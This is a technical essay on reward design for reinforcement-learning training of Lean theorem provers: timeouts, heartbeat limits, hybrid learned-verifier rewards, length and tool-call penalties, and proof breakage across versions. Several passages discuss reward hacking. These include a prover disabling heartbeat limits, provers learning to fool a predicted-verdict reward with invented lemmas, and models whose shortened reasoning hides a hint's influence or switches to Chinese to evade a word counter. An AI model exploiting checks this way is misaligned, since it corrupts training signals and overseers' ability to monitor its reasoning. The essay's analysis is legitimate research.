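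Heartbeats are better for limiting the computation used to train a prover or compile a library. A training system usually checks many proofs at once, and they can slow one another down, which makes a reward based on seconds noisy. Heartbeats avoid most of this noise. Seconds are still useful for measuring the final result, since a library's maintainers care more about the total build time than about the average percentage change per proof.

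The number of distinct nodes in the proof term is useful for estimating storage and for finding short commands that expand into thousands of cases. A penalty based on this number would not account for failed searches or calculations in the kernel, and it would be much larger in some areas of mathematics than in others for the same amount of text.

Kernel time matters most to people who recheck finished proofs with an independent checker. The checker works from the proof term and doesn't rerun the tactics, so it skips the long `nlinarith` search in the triangle problem but has to repeat the full computation in a proof by `decide`.

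## Time limits and proofs that barely fit inside them

A time limit penalizes slow proofs even if the reward has no term for time. A valid proof keeps its full reward if checking finishes within the limit and loses all of it otherwise.

GRPO can turn that loss into a strong penalty on a valid proof. If all eight proofs in a group are valid but Lean runs out of time on one, that proof gets an advantage of about −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong proof in the group.

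The limit also changes which methods are worth trying, because the prover usually can't tell in advance how long Lean will take. Suppose splitting a problem into cases gives a valid proof 90% of the time, but Lean can check only 60% of those proofs within the limit. A more direct argument is valid 60% of the time, and Lean can always check it within the limit. The case split has an expected reward of 0.54 and the direct argument 0.60, so training favors the direct argument even though it produces invalid proofs four times as often.

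### What Lean counts as a heartbeat

Lean's built-in limit is measured in heartbeats instead of seconds. One heartbeat is a thousand small memory allocations, according to de Moura's reply to a question from Dorais on the Lean community's forum (*Heartbeats*, 2021). The default limit is typically 200,000 heartbeats, according to Mathlib's documentation, or about 200 million allocations. A one-word proof that 42 = 6 × 7 uses around 51 heartbeats.

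Lean resets the counter before each command, such as a theorem or a definition. A proof that exceeds the limit can therefore pass if its author breaks it into separate lemmas, even if the total work stays the same. This gives a prover a small incentive to organize its proofs.

A user can change the limit for one theorem by writing a line above it:

```lean
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in
```

Setting the number to 0 turns the limit off. In the forum discussion that Morrison started, another contributor called adding or raising this option a "code smell", a sign that the proof may need rework. The option is ordinary Lean text, so a prover can write it too, and a heartbeat limit constrains the prover only if the training system rejects proofs that change it.

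The `maxHeartbeats` option doesn't always work as users expect. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases*, set the limit to a million on the command line and a billion in the file, and still got an error that Lean had reached 200,000. The discussion ended without an explanation.

The heartbeat limit also leaves several kinds of work partly or wholly uncounted:

- A program that allocates a few very large blocks of memory uses few heartbeats, as de Moura pointed out, even if it fills the computer's memory.
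- A long calculation that allocates little memory barely moves the counter. The Lean Language Reference describes a function that programmers can use to add heartbeats for such code.
- Lean can stop a task only when the running code checks the counter. When Aniva (2024), in *Execute monad with timeout*, asked about using heartbeats as a timeout, the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich answered that the code has to make this check often enough. Lean's basic functions do so.
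- Typeclass inference tracks its heartbeats separately, according to Lean's documentation.
- The kernel may keep a separate count. In Lean 3, the previous version, Baanen (2022), in *Timeout in the kernel*, had a proof that took less than half a second to elaborate and then timed out in the kernel, which apparently started counting from zero.

Parallel processing also complicates penalties based on heartbeats. Lean can now elaborate theorems in separate threads, each with its own heartbeat count. Kudryashov (2025), in *Is count_heartbeats broken*, suspected that this had broken Mathlib's command for counting heartbeats. Another user then found a lemma for which the command reported 336 heartbeats with parallel elaboration on and 126,266 with it off. A reward based on the first number would have barely penalized a slow proof. Morrison proposed a fix that turns parallel elaboration off during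 the count.

### Limits in seconds

A timeout in seconds covers all of this work, because the clock keeps running whatever the program is doing. But whether a proof finishes in time then depends on the computer's speed and workload.

A proof can also pass one kind of limit and fail the other. In a 2023 post on the forum, the mathematician Terence Tao described a lemma that compiled in about 40 seconds with the limit set to 400,000 heartbeats, twice the default. It would fail under many of the timeouts that developers use in training.

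Some developers use only a time limit in seconds. Kim and Yun's sample training prompt turns off the heartbeat limit with `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which leaves only their 15-second timeout. Ji and colleagues' prompt for Leanabell-Prover-V2 contains the same line.

A proof from such a system may not compile in an ordinary file with the default limit. Goedel-Prover-V2's PutnamBench proofs, for example, averaged 221,000 heartbeats before shortening. Some of them would need a raised limit, or someone to split them into lemmas.

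Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, set both kinds of limit, 800,000 heartbeats and 180 seconds per command, when they collected proofs for a benchmark. Any limit on checking time encourages the use of the tactic `native_decide`, but the checks they ran beforehand did not block it.

Kim and Yun compared training with timeouts of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because Lean often couldn't finish checking even fairly simple proofs, which left too few successes to learn from. The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30.

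They hypothesize that the shorter limits removed overly complex proofs and so encouraged the prover to write concise ones, which generalized better to new problems. If so, a timeout can have the same benefit as a mild length penalty. Their prover wrote proofs of at most 1,024 tokens with no reasoning text, so the result may not apply to provers that write much longer proofs.

### Sixty seconds against thirteen

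Milikic and colleagues tested the effect of a shorter time limit in a larger experiment. They used GRPO to train a prover with 8 billion parameters on about 21,800 theorems. In each training step, the prover attempted each of 128 theorems eight times, and 64 copies of Lean checked the 1,024 attempts in parallel.

With a limit of 60 seconds per proof, checking took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step. A 13-second limit cut the checking to about 90 seconds and the whole step to 720. The other 630 seconds went on writing the proofs and updating the prover. These are the results on all 488 miniF2F problems:

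| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 seconds |
| 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 seconds |

The shorter limit reduced the gain in pass@1 from 8.6 points to 6.0. Every prover had the same 180 seconds per proof in the final test, so the difference comes from what they learned.

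Milikic and colleagues trained only one prover under each limit, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. The pass@1 scores each have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but this measures only how much the score varies when the same trained prover is retested. The gap in pass@32 is even less certain, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.1 points.

The comparison also gives both provers the same number of theorems, not the same amount of time. In the 50 hours that the 60-second run took, the 13-second run could have completed about 248 steps instead of 170. Whether the extra steps would have closed the gap is unknown.

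The gap probably exists because a short limit rejects valid proofs. To see how often even the longer limit did this, Milikic and colleagues examined 24,576 attempts, of which 870 had timed out. They rechecked those 870 with a 600-second limit. Lean accepted 463, rejected 334 and still hadn't finished checking the other 73.

Of the timed-out attempts that Lean could resolve, 58.1% were valid, compared with 63.9% of the attempts that had finished the first time. Running past 60 seconds was therefore only weak evidence that a proof was wrong. The limit had rejected about 3% of all the proofs now known to be valid. Milikic and colleagues don't give the figure for a 13-second limit, but it must be at least as high on the same proofs and computers.

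These numbers make it hard to justify treating a timeout as worse than an error. Milikic and colleagues penalized a timeout by an extra 0.02, and GRPO can magnify even a penalty this small. Suppose that seven of eight attempts end in errors and the eighth times out. If there are no other penalties, standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, gives the timed-out attempt an advantage of −2.65, even though it may be the only valid proof in the group.

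Kim and Yun made the opposite choice and gave a reward of 0 to each tactic in a timed-out proof, instead of the small penalty for tactics in a rejected proof. This fits the recheck better, although it could encourage a prover to submit slow proofs when it has no promising approach.

Another option is to keep the long limit and buy more processors. Milikic and colleagues note that Kimina-Prover Preview used 640 processor cores for checking during training. But on their own system, running 96 checks in parallel instead of 64 increased the speed by less than 1%, probably because each batch had to wait for a few very slow proofs.

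### Predicting Lean's answer

Milikic and colleagues' main proposal is a hybrid reward, which uses a predicted verdict whenever Lean takes too long. They trained two language models on 4.84 million Lean programs for which they already had Lean's verdict. The first estimates the probability that Lean will accept a proof. If the probability is at least 50%, the second model copies out the proof and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean will produce. The system predicts success only if both models classify the proof as valid.

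During training, Lean and the two models work on the same batch at the same time. When the models finish, after about 90 seconds, the system stops Lean. By then Lean has returned verdicts for about 43% of the proofs. The system keeps those verdicts and uses predictions for nearly all the rest.

The predictions were right for 87.8% of 68,932 proofs by three public provers. The models also accepted 371 of the 463 valid proofs that had timed out at 60 seconds, so the hybrid reward largely removes the hidden penalty on slow proofs.

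The following table compares the hybrid reward with versions that used weaker predictors or left Lean out:

| Source of the reward | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and both models | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Lean and both models, second run | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Both models, without Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Lean and the first model only | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Lean and a much smaller classifier | 48.4% | 63.1% |

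With both models, the prover matched the pass@1 score it reached under the 60-second limit, and its steps were as short as under the 13-second limit. Its pass@32 score also stayed close to the starting model's 72.8%. A second run gave similar results, so the first is less likely to have been luck.

The main risk is that the prover learns to write proofs that fool the predictor. One proof in the benchmark cites a lemma called `orderOf_conj`, which Lean rejects as unknown, but the second model predicted that the proof was valid. A prover rewarded for such proofs could learn to invent plausible lemmas.

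Milikic and colleagues tracked this risk by running Lean on the prover's attempts afterward. The two models together accepted 17.8% of the wrong proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250, after the researchers had extended the run. The small classifier's acceptance rate for wrong proofs rose from 87.6% to 99.6%, and the prover trained with it ended up weaker than before training.

The rise for the two-model system could mean that the prover was exploiting it. It could also mean that the prover was improving, and that its wrong proofs were closer to being right and so harder to detect. Either way, the reward becomes less accurate as training goes on. Milikic and colleagues suggest retraining the predictor on new verdicts from Lean, but they didn't test this.

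The hybrid reward could also encourage slow proofs, because a prediction of validity doesn't account for how long Lean would take to check the proof. Milikic and colleagues don't report whether checking times changed, but any slowdown didn't prevent the prover from doing well under the final test's 180-second limit.

Milikic and colleagues estimate that a training run needs about 270 GPU-hours with the hybrid reward and 400 with the 60-second limit. Training the two models and the small classifier took 740 GPU-hours, so a developer starting from nothing would need about six runs to save as much computation as that training used. Other developers can skip this training because the models have been released, but the models learned the behavior of Lean 4.15, a version from January 2025.

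### Leaving a margin

A prover trained with a hard time limit may write proofs that pass in training but fail elsewhere. Suppose Lean takes 12 seconds on average to check a proof. The time varies with the load on the computer, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 second. Under a 13-second limit, the proof passes 84% of the time. On a computer that is 10% slower, the average rises to 13.2 seconds and, with the same spread, the proof passes only 42% of the time.

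Because the checking time varies, the prover does have some reason to stay below the limit. That reason disappears once the proof passes almost every time:

| Average checking time in training | Passes in training | Passes on a computer 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 84% | 42% |
| 11 seconds | 98% | 82% |
| 10 seconds | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 seconds | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Cutting a proof's checking time from 10 seconds to 9 raises the expected training reward by only about 0.001. But on a computer that is 30% slower, the same cut raises the proof's chance of passing from 50% to 90%.

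Some checking systems retry a proof after a timeout, which further weakens the incentive to write faster proofs. Milikic and colleagues did this in a speed test of their system. If the two attempts are independent, a retry raises the 12-second proof's pass rate from 84% to 97%. On the slower computer, the proof would still fail about a third of the time.

A time limit alone does not push proofs toward it, because a 12-second proof earns no more reward than a 1-second proof. Proofs would cluster just below the limit only if slower methods had some other advantage, such as using fewer tactics under a length penalty or being more likely to produce a valid proof.

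To test whether time limits shape proofs, researchers could train the same prover under limits of 13 and 60 seconds and compare the checking times of its accepted proofs. If the times in each run clustered just under that run's limit, that would be strong evidence that the limits had shaped the proofs. Milikic and colleagues trained provers under these two limits, but they report pass rates and not the distribution of checking times.

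A graded penalty would encourage the prover to leave a larger margin. A valid proof could receive the full reward up to 6.5 seconds, half the limit. The reward would then fall steadily to 0.5 at 13 seconds and drop to 0 beyond that. With the same variation in checking times, the expected reward would be about 0.50 for the 12-second proof, 0.73 for the 10-second proof and 0.81 for the 9-second proof. Cutting the checking time from 10 seconds to 9 would raise the expected reward by about 0.08, about sixty times as much as under the hard limit.

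Applying no penalty in the first half of the time range also limits the problem caused by GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every proof in a group is valid and takes less than 6.5 seconds, the rewards are all equal and the prover learns nothing from small differences in time. Above 6.5 seconds, random variation in the computer's speed could still produce full-strength advantages. Like a penalty per tactic, a graded time penalty can also lead a prover to choose a fast method over a slower, more reliable one.

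A simpler way to leave a margin is to make the time limit in training shorter than the limit users will have. A proof that barely passes at 13 seconds in training is well within a 180-second limit. However, a shorter limit also rejects more valid proofs during training, which probably explains the lower scores of the prover that Milikic and colleagues trained with the 13-second limit.

Even heartbeat counts can vary slightly from run to run. Mathlib's documentation gives the example of a tiny definition that used between 7 and 8 heartbeats in each of ten runs. Changes to the library are a bigger problem. If a change makes a tactic do 10% more work, a proof that barely fit within its heartbeat limit can fail, just as a proof that barely fit within a timeout can fail on a slower computer.

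Mathlib's command for counting heartbeats leaves some room for such changes by suggesting the smallest sufficient limit from the series 200,000, 400,000, 800,000 and so on. The margin varies widely between proofs. With a limit of 400,000, a proof that needs 210,000 heartbeats has a margin of 90%, while one that needs 390,000 has less than 3%. In the discussion that Morrison started, another contributor objected that doubling the limit was too generous and proposed a margin of 10% to 20%, so that people would still notice when a change had made a proof much slower.

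A modest margin works only if small changes have small effects on checking time. In program verifiers such as Dafny and F*, small changes often have large effects, a problem known as solver instability. These verifiers send each claim about a program to an automatic solver, which searches for a proof within a time or resource limit. Renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions doesn't change the claim's meaning, but it can make the solver search in a different order and run out of time.

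Small edits can greatly slow proof checking in Lean too. The miniF2F proof that became 15 times slower without `try omega` would originally have used less than 40% of a 13-second limit, but the slower version would have exceeded it.

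## Charging for reasoning text and for calls to the checker

The finished proof is often a small part of the text a prover writes. It follows informal working, abandoned drafts and, in some systems, replies from Lean. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), on ByteDance's successor to Seed-Prover, reports an average of about 28,000 tokens per attempt early in reinforcement learning. Developers can reduce this computation by penalizing the text or the calls to Lean, but the prover needs both to find proofs.

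### Three ways to charge for text

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 with a reward that compares each answer's length with the others in its group. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the formula. If the shortest answer in the group has n_min tokens and the longest has n_max, an answer of n tokens gets the length score

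s = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

A correct answer earns 1 + βs, where β sets the strength of the length reward. A wrong answer earns βs if s is negative and 0 otherwise, so it never gains by being short. For a group of four answers, the adjustments are:

| Length in tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the answer is correct | +0.5β | +0.25β | 0 | −0.5β |
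| Added if the answer is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5β |

Long wrong answers are still penalized, so this is not quite a gated penalty. If all four answers are wrong, standard GRPO gives the longest an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, whatever the value of β. The score also ignores how much the lengths differ. Answers of 2,000 and 2,010 tokens are scored as far apart as answers of 2,000 and 20,000, so the pressure to shorten does not fade as the lengths converge.

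*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training method used for Leanabell-Prover-V2, penalizes only answers that come close to the length limit. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Up to 16,384 tokens there is no penalty. From there it rises in a straight line to 1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens:

penalty = (n − 16,384) / 4,096

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5. A correct answer at the limit earns 0, which is still more than any wrong answer earns. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so a failure near the limit scores lower than a short one. But DAPO never trains on a group whose rewards differ only because of length, since it discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. *ReSPO* (2026) uses the same rule with a threshold of 4,096 tokens and a limit of 8,192.

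The penalty addresses a problem much like the one with timeouts. An answer that hits the limit is cut off and counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. When DAPO ignored such answers in training, its model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, rose from 30% to 36%. Adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. The AIME problems are informal and have whole-number answers. Leanabell-Prover-V2 apparently did not use the penalty, since Ji and colleagues list only rewards for format and for Lean's verdict.

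In target-length training, the developer puts a length in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and penalizes any departure from it. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a target of b tokens, the reward is

R = c − α|b − n|

The user can then choose how long the model thinks. Because answers that are too short also lose reward, the model gains nothing by giving up early, unless the target is very short. But the length penalty applies to every attempt, whether or not it is correct. If α were 0.0003, a correct answer that missed its target by more than 3,333 tokens would earn less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. In a group where every attempt fails, the rewards would differ only because of length, so the model would learn only to match the requested length.

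Some developers go further and reward length in wrong answers. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Autothink, whose reward falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for wrong ones. This is meant to keep correct answers short without discouraging a thorough search when the model is stuck.

### A length preference hidden in the averaging

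A developer can end up with much the same preference without a length term. GRPO gives each answer one advantage but updates the model token by token, so the developer must choose how to average over tokens. The original method averages within each answer and then across the answers in the group, while DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once.

Suppose that a group consists of two answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000. The weights are:

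| | 1,000-token answer | 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged within each answer: weight per token | 1/2,000 | 1/20,000 |
| Averaged within each answer: share of the total | 50% | 50% |
| Averaged over all tokens: weight per token | 1/11,000 | 1/11,000 |
| Averaged over all tokens: share of the total | 9% | 91% |

Averaging within each answer gives each token in a long answer a tenth of the weight it would have in an answer one-tenth as long. Training therefore discourages long failures less per token than short ones, and reinforces short successes more per token than long ones. This favors short successes and long failures, as in Autothink, though the effect is unintended.

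Averaging over all tokens removes this preference but lets long answers dominate the update, as *HISPO* (2026) points out about DAPO. Equal weight per token is the more natural choice for a developer who wants to raise the average reward, because the exact formula for improving that average does not divide by the length of the answer.

DAPO reports that, as expected, its model's answers grew unhealthily long with averaging within each answer. The very long ones often contained gibberish and repetition, which training did too little to discourage. Averaging over all tokens instead raised the AIME score by only one point, from 41% to 42%, but made training more stable.

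The difference was larger in Lean. Ji and colleagues' prover revises its drafts, so its answers are longer than usual and vary greatly in length. Training collapsed when they averaged within each answer. When they averaged over all tokens, training stayed stable and the answers grew slightly longer. They attribute the collapse to the weak signal from long answers, which they say kept the prover from learning the reasoning in them.

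This is the clearest evidence from a formal prover that the treatment of length can ruin training. But Ji and colleagues describe the collapsed run as a GRPO run, and GRPO also lacks DAPO's other changes, such as discarding groups whose results are all the same. If the collapsed run lacked those too, the averaging may not be the whole cause.

### Accuracy and self-checking

No published work appears to compare training a formal prover with and without a penalty on reasoning text. Most existing experiments use informal mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with a known one.

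The results of a length penalty depend heavily on its design. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several designs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A fixed penalty for every reasoning step badly hurt accuracy on hard problem sets such as AIME, probably because it discouraged the depth those problems need. Spreading the total penalty evenly across the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with answers of 4,676 tokens. The paper's proposed method, which penalizes some steps more than others, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

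*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often lowers accuracy, even when the penalty is gated. By contrast, *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* reports much shorter answers with equal or better performance in four settings. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are hard to tune and don't adapt as the model improves. They set a length limit and adjust the penalty automatically during training. Methods of this kind increase the penalty while answers are too long and reduce it once they fit.

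The good results do not guarantee similar results in theorem proving. A model that answers most questions correctly writes a lot of text it doesn't need, whereas a prover working on theorems that it solves once in thirty attempts may need all of its text.

A discount on later rewards, like TacticZero's, indirectly penalizes length, and one experiment suggests how this might do damage. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with a steeper discount on the reward for a correct answer, it switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned any that didn't seem to lead straight to the answer. For a prover, that would mean dropping a good lemma after one failed attempt to prove it.

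### Whether the shorter text still reports the reasoning

The kernel checks the proof regardless of the reasoning text, so misleading text can't make a false theorem pass. But a proof that ends in `nlinarith` may hide its main argument, and then the reasoning text is the only place a reader could find it. A developer who penalizes both tactics and reasoning text encourages the prover to shorten both.

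Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether shorter text is still a good guide to a model's behavior. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition problems, using the Kimi reward, a hard length limit, or target lengths. They tried the target-length models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 combinations of model and length setting in all. The tests did not involve mathematics.

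In one test, other models saw a question, the trained model's answer and sometimes its reasoning, then predicted how the trained model would answer a similar question. The score is the share of prediction errors that seeing the reasoning removes. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, errors fall from 30% to 21%, so the score is 9/30, or 30%.

This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. Target-length training shortened one model's text by about 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But heavy shortening does not always make the text less informative. The Kimi reward shortened another model's text by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, and the hard limit shortened the text of two models by 42% and 29% without lowering their scores.

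Most of the losses came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. Before training, one model diagnosed diabetes in every patient with a diabetic glucose level, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with target lengths, it diagnosed diabetes in 91% of samples for those patients and in a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still gave glucose as the deciding factor, but that no longer predicted the answer well. Across all 15 combinations, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at only 0.46 with the change in length.

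Less self-checking could explain this, since the answer of a model that doesn't recheck its first impression will depend more on chance. That explanation is a guess, but the effect matters for provers because it would be hard to learn from a prover whose stated plan no longer predicts its proof.

In the other test, the question contained a misleading hint, and a monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether the hint had changed the answer. Hints about a user's opinions remained easy to detect even in text up to 70% shorter. Hints in medical questions, such as a remark that most colleagues favor a certain answer, were harder to detect after the heaviest shortening. With a target of 512 tokens, one model's score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

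The hint's influence became harder to see in two ways. One model stopped mentioning the hint, and the share of responses in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored it rose from 6% to 40%. Another model still mentioned the hint, but only as confirming its own argument. The size of the effect depended more on how much training had shortened a model's text than on the text's final length, so a 1,000-token text may be informative from one model but not from another.

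Lewis-Lim and colleagues also summarize two earlier studies that disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect, but their models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. A counter that splits text at spaces would count a Chinese sentence as one word. Many readers can no longer follow the reasoning, even if it is as complete as before.

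Researchers could run a similar test on provers that use Lean. If the reasoning text cites a theorem, such as the weighted AM-GM inequality, a program can check whether the proof term contains it. Comparing how often the two match before and after training with a penalty on reasoning text would show whether the shorter text still describes the proof, or at least its main lemmas.

### A price on each call to Lean

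Many provers now call Lean while still working on a proof. Ji and colleagues measured the benefit of a single call. With 32 attempts per problem, one version of their prover solved 64.7% of the miniF2F test problems with its first drafts alone, and 68.4% when it could revise once using Lean's result. A version built on a stronger model improved from 75.4% to 76.6%. Calling Lean carried no penalty for either version. During training, the stronger version used Lean more often, until it was checking its work on almost every problem.

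Seed-Prover 1.5 calls Lean on one lemma at a time and keeps the lemmas that pass. It can also search Mathlib and run Python programs. Its reward is 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't penalize calls or text, but each attempt is limited to 28 calls and 64,000 tokens. During training, the average number of calls fell from about 15 to 10 and the average length from 28,000 tokens to 17,000, while the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

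Part of this saving is automatic, because an attempt ends as soon as Lean verifies the theorem, and better provers finish sooner. This is a reason to doubt that a penalty is necessary. Some subjects also need more calls than others. Seed-Prover 1.5 averaged one or two library searches per attempt on Putnam problems and about ten on a set of graduate-level algebra problems, so a fixed penalty per search would mostly affect advanced mathematics.

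Without a penalty, though, the number of calls can also grow. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) shows redundant calls rising steadily as a small model was trained with GRPO to answer questions that require several searches.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, designed a charge for models that use search engines or run code. A wrong answer earns 0. In the simpler of their two versions, a correct answer with m calls earns

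R = cos(πm / (2m + c))

where c is the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of 3, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.81 with one, 0.62 with two and 0.50 with three. With Seed-Prover 1.5's maximum of 28, the first call would cost only about 0.005, and a proof with ten calls would earn 0.79.

Their version for GRPO compares each answer with the fewest calls, n, that have ever produced a correct answer to the same question. If n is at least 1, the formula simplifies to

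R = sin(πm / (m + n))

so an answer that matches the record earns 1. This makes the reward sensitive to luck. If the record for a theorem is five calls, a ten-call proof earns 0.87. If one attempt then happens to succeed with a single call, the same ten-call proof earns 0.28 from then on.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the call reward to the correctness reward instead of multiplying the two. The model then received more reward for making fewer calls even when its answer was wrong, which is another form of the incentive to give up early.

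The multiplied reward worked well for search. On questions that each require several facts, one model made 73% fewer calls, and its accuracy was 36.6% instead of 38.0%. The reward worked less well for informal mathematics. On AIME 2024, a small model that could run code went from 2.0 calls per problem to 0.6, and its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. That is a difference of two problems out of 30 in a preliminary experiment without tuning, so it is weak evidence by itself. But accuracy also fell on the 2025 problems, from 23.3% to 17.5%.

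*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) penalizes calls only when the answer is correct and the model solves the problem in more than a fifth of its attempts. It also limits how much the penalty can change an answer's advantage. On grade-school problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 0.83 code calls per problem to 0.02, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024 it made 28% fewer calls and its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%, but on another competition set its accuracy fell by 2.4 points. This suggests that a penalty on calls can be harmless if it is not applied to hard problems.

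The timing of the penalty may also matter. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid its tools before it has learned when they help.

Penalties on calls and on reasoning text can also work against each other. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), models that thought at length before each call made fewer calls, and more than 70% of those calls succeeded. Models that thought briefly made many calls, with a much lower success rate. A penalty on reasoning text could therefore lead a prover to call Lean more often.

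### When skipping a check pays

Suppose that a prover has written a draft that is valid with probability p. It can submit the draft, or it can first pay a price κ to have Lean check it. If the draft is wrong, the error message leads to a valid revision with probability r. With the check, the chance of success is

q = p + (1 − p)r

Under a gated charge, the check earns q(1 − κ) on average and skipping it earns p. Skipping pays more when κ > (q − p)/q. If failed attempts pay for their calls too, skipping pays more when κ > q − p. Here are three cases:

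| | Easy theorem | Medium theorem | Hard theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is valid (p) | 95% | 60% | 2% |
| Error message leads to a repair (r) | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| Success with a check (q) | 97.5% | 70% | 4.9% |
| Skipping pays above this price, gated charge | 0.026 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Skipping pays above this price, charge on every attempt | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.029 |

A gated penalty of 0.05 removes the check only on the easy theorem, where checking helps little. Applying the same penalty to every attempt also removes the check on the hard theorem, where checking more than doubles the chance of success. With a maximum of three calls, Wang and colleagues' formula penalizes the first call by 0.19, which is enough to remove the check on the medium theorem too.

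These thresholds assume that the prover responds to average rewards. In groups where every attempt succeeds, GRPO's rescaling can make even a tiny penalty on checking discourage it as strongly as a large one would.

### Intermediate checks and the final check

The check in this example is an intermediate one. If the prover skips it and the draft is wrong, Lean rejects the submission and the attempt is wasted. Without the check, the prover would need about 1.67 attempts per proof of the medium theorem instead of 1.43. The extra attempts can easily use more compute than the charge was meant to save, since each may take thousands of tokens.

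Skipping the final check is far more serious, because an invalid proof could then count as a success. In the medium case, 40% of unchecked drafts are wrong. If a training system accepted the prover's claim that a draft was valid, it would reward the wrong drafts too, and a penalty per call to the checker would mean that checking a draft earned less reward than skipping the check.

Published provers generally can't choose to skip the final check. Ji and colleagues base the reward on Lean's verdict, and an attempt by Seed-Prover 1.5 succeeds only when Lean verifies the final theorem. A penalty on intermediate calls can't make such a system accept a false theorem, as long as the system always runs the final check and doesn't penalize the prover for it. The remaining dangers are in the final check itself, which might use a predicted verdict instead of Lean's or accept an axiom in place of the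 kernel's calculation.

A proof that passes intermediate checks still needs a final one. As Kim and Yun point out, a tactic that runs without an error is a sound step, but the proof may still have open goals. Seed-Prover 1.5 even relies on checks of incomplete proofs. A separate model writes an outline in which each lemma has the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, and Lean confirms that the theorem would follow from the lemmas. The outline passes even though the lemmas are unproved and one could be false. The final check therefore has to reject placeholders. It also has to run on the exact text that the prover submits, because an edit after the last successful check can break a proof.

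*Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean. If the agent declares success when its latest Lean check has failed, the program running it rejects the claim. The prompt also includes an instruction to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original, but the program doesn't enforce it. A penalty on checks would make this one the easiest to skip, and Lean wouldn't detect the resulting errors, because a mistranslated statement can still have a valid proof.

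## Which proofs survive a change of library version

A proof that earned the full reward in training can fail under a later version of Lean or Mathlib. A reward based on a single version doesn't measure durability, and a length penalty could increase or reduce it.

### How an accepted proof breaks

A proof often fails after an update just because it uses a name that no longer exists. When Mathlib's contributors rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. After that, any proof that uses the old name fails. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of repairs after an update are simple, such as replacing an old theorem name, correcting the name of an imported file or adjusting the syntax.

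A theorem's statement can break too. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a problem whose statement uses `Complex.abs` for the absolute value of a complex number. The statement no longer compiles under Lean 4.24.0 and needs ‖z‖ instead. When a statement breaks, every proof of the theorem fails, whatever its style.

Luan, Sanan and colleagues, in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, ran old Isabelle proofs under newer releases and collected 12,079 failures. Their examples include subtler causes, most of which have counterparts in Lean:

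- A lemma can change form but not meaning. Isabelle's developers swapped the arguments of one predicate, and a proof that applied a rule about it stopped working.
- Options change. A new name for one option of `metis` broke the calls that used the old name. In Lean, the repair tool in *AXLE* (2026) cleans up `set_option` commands that refer to options that no longer exist.
- Default rules for reading formulas change. Isabelle2023 gave one operator a higher precedence, and it could no longer parse some older statements.
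- Automation takes a different path. With new rules to try, or the same rules in a different order, a search may get stuck or run out of time.

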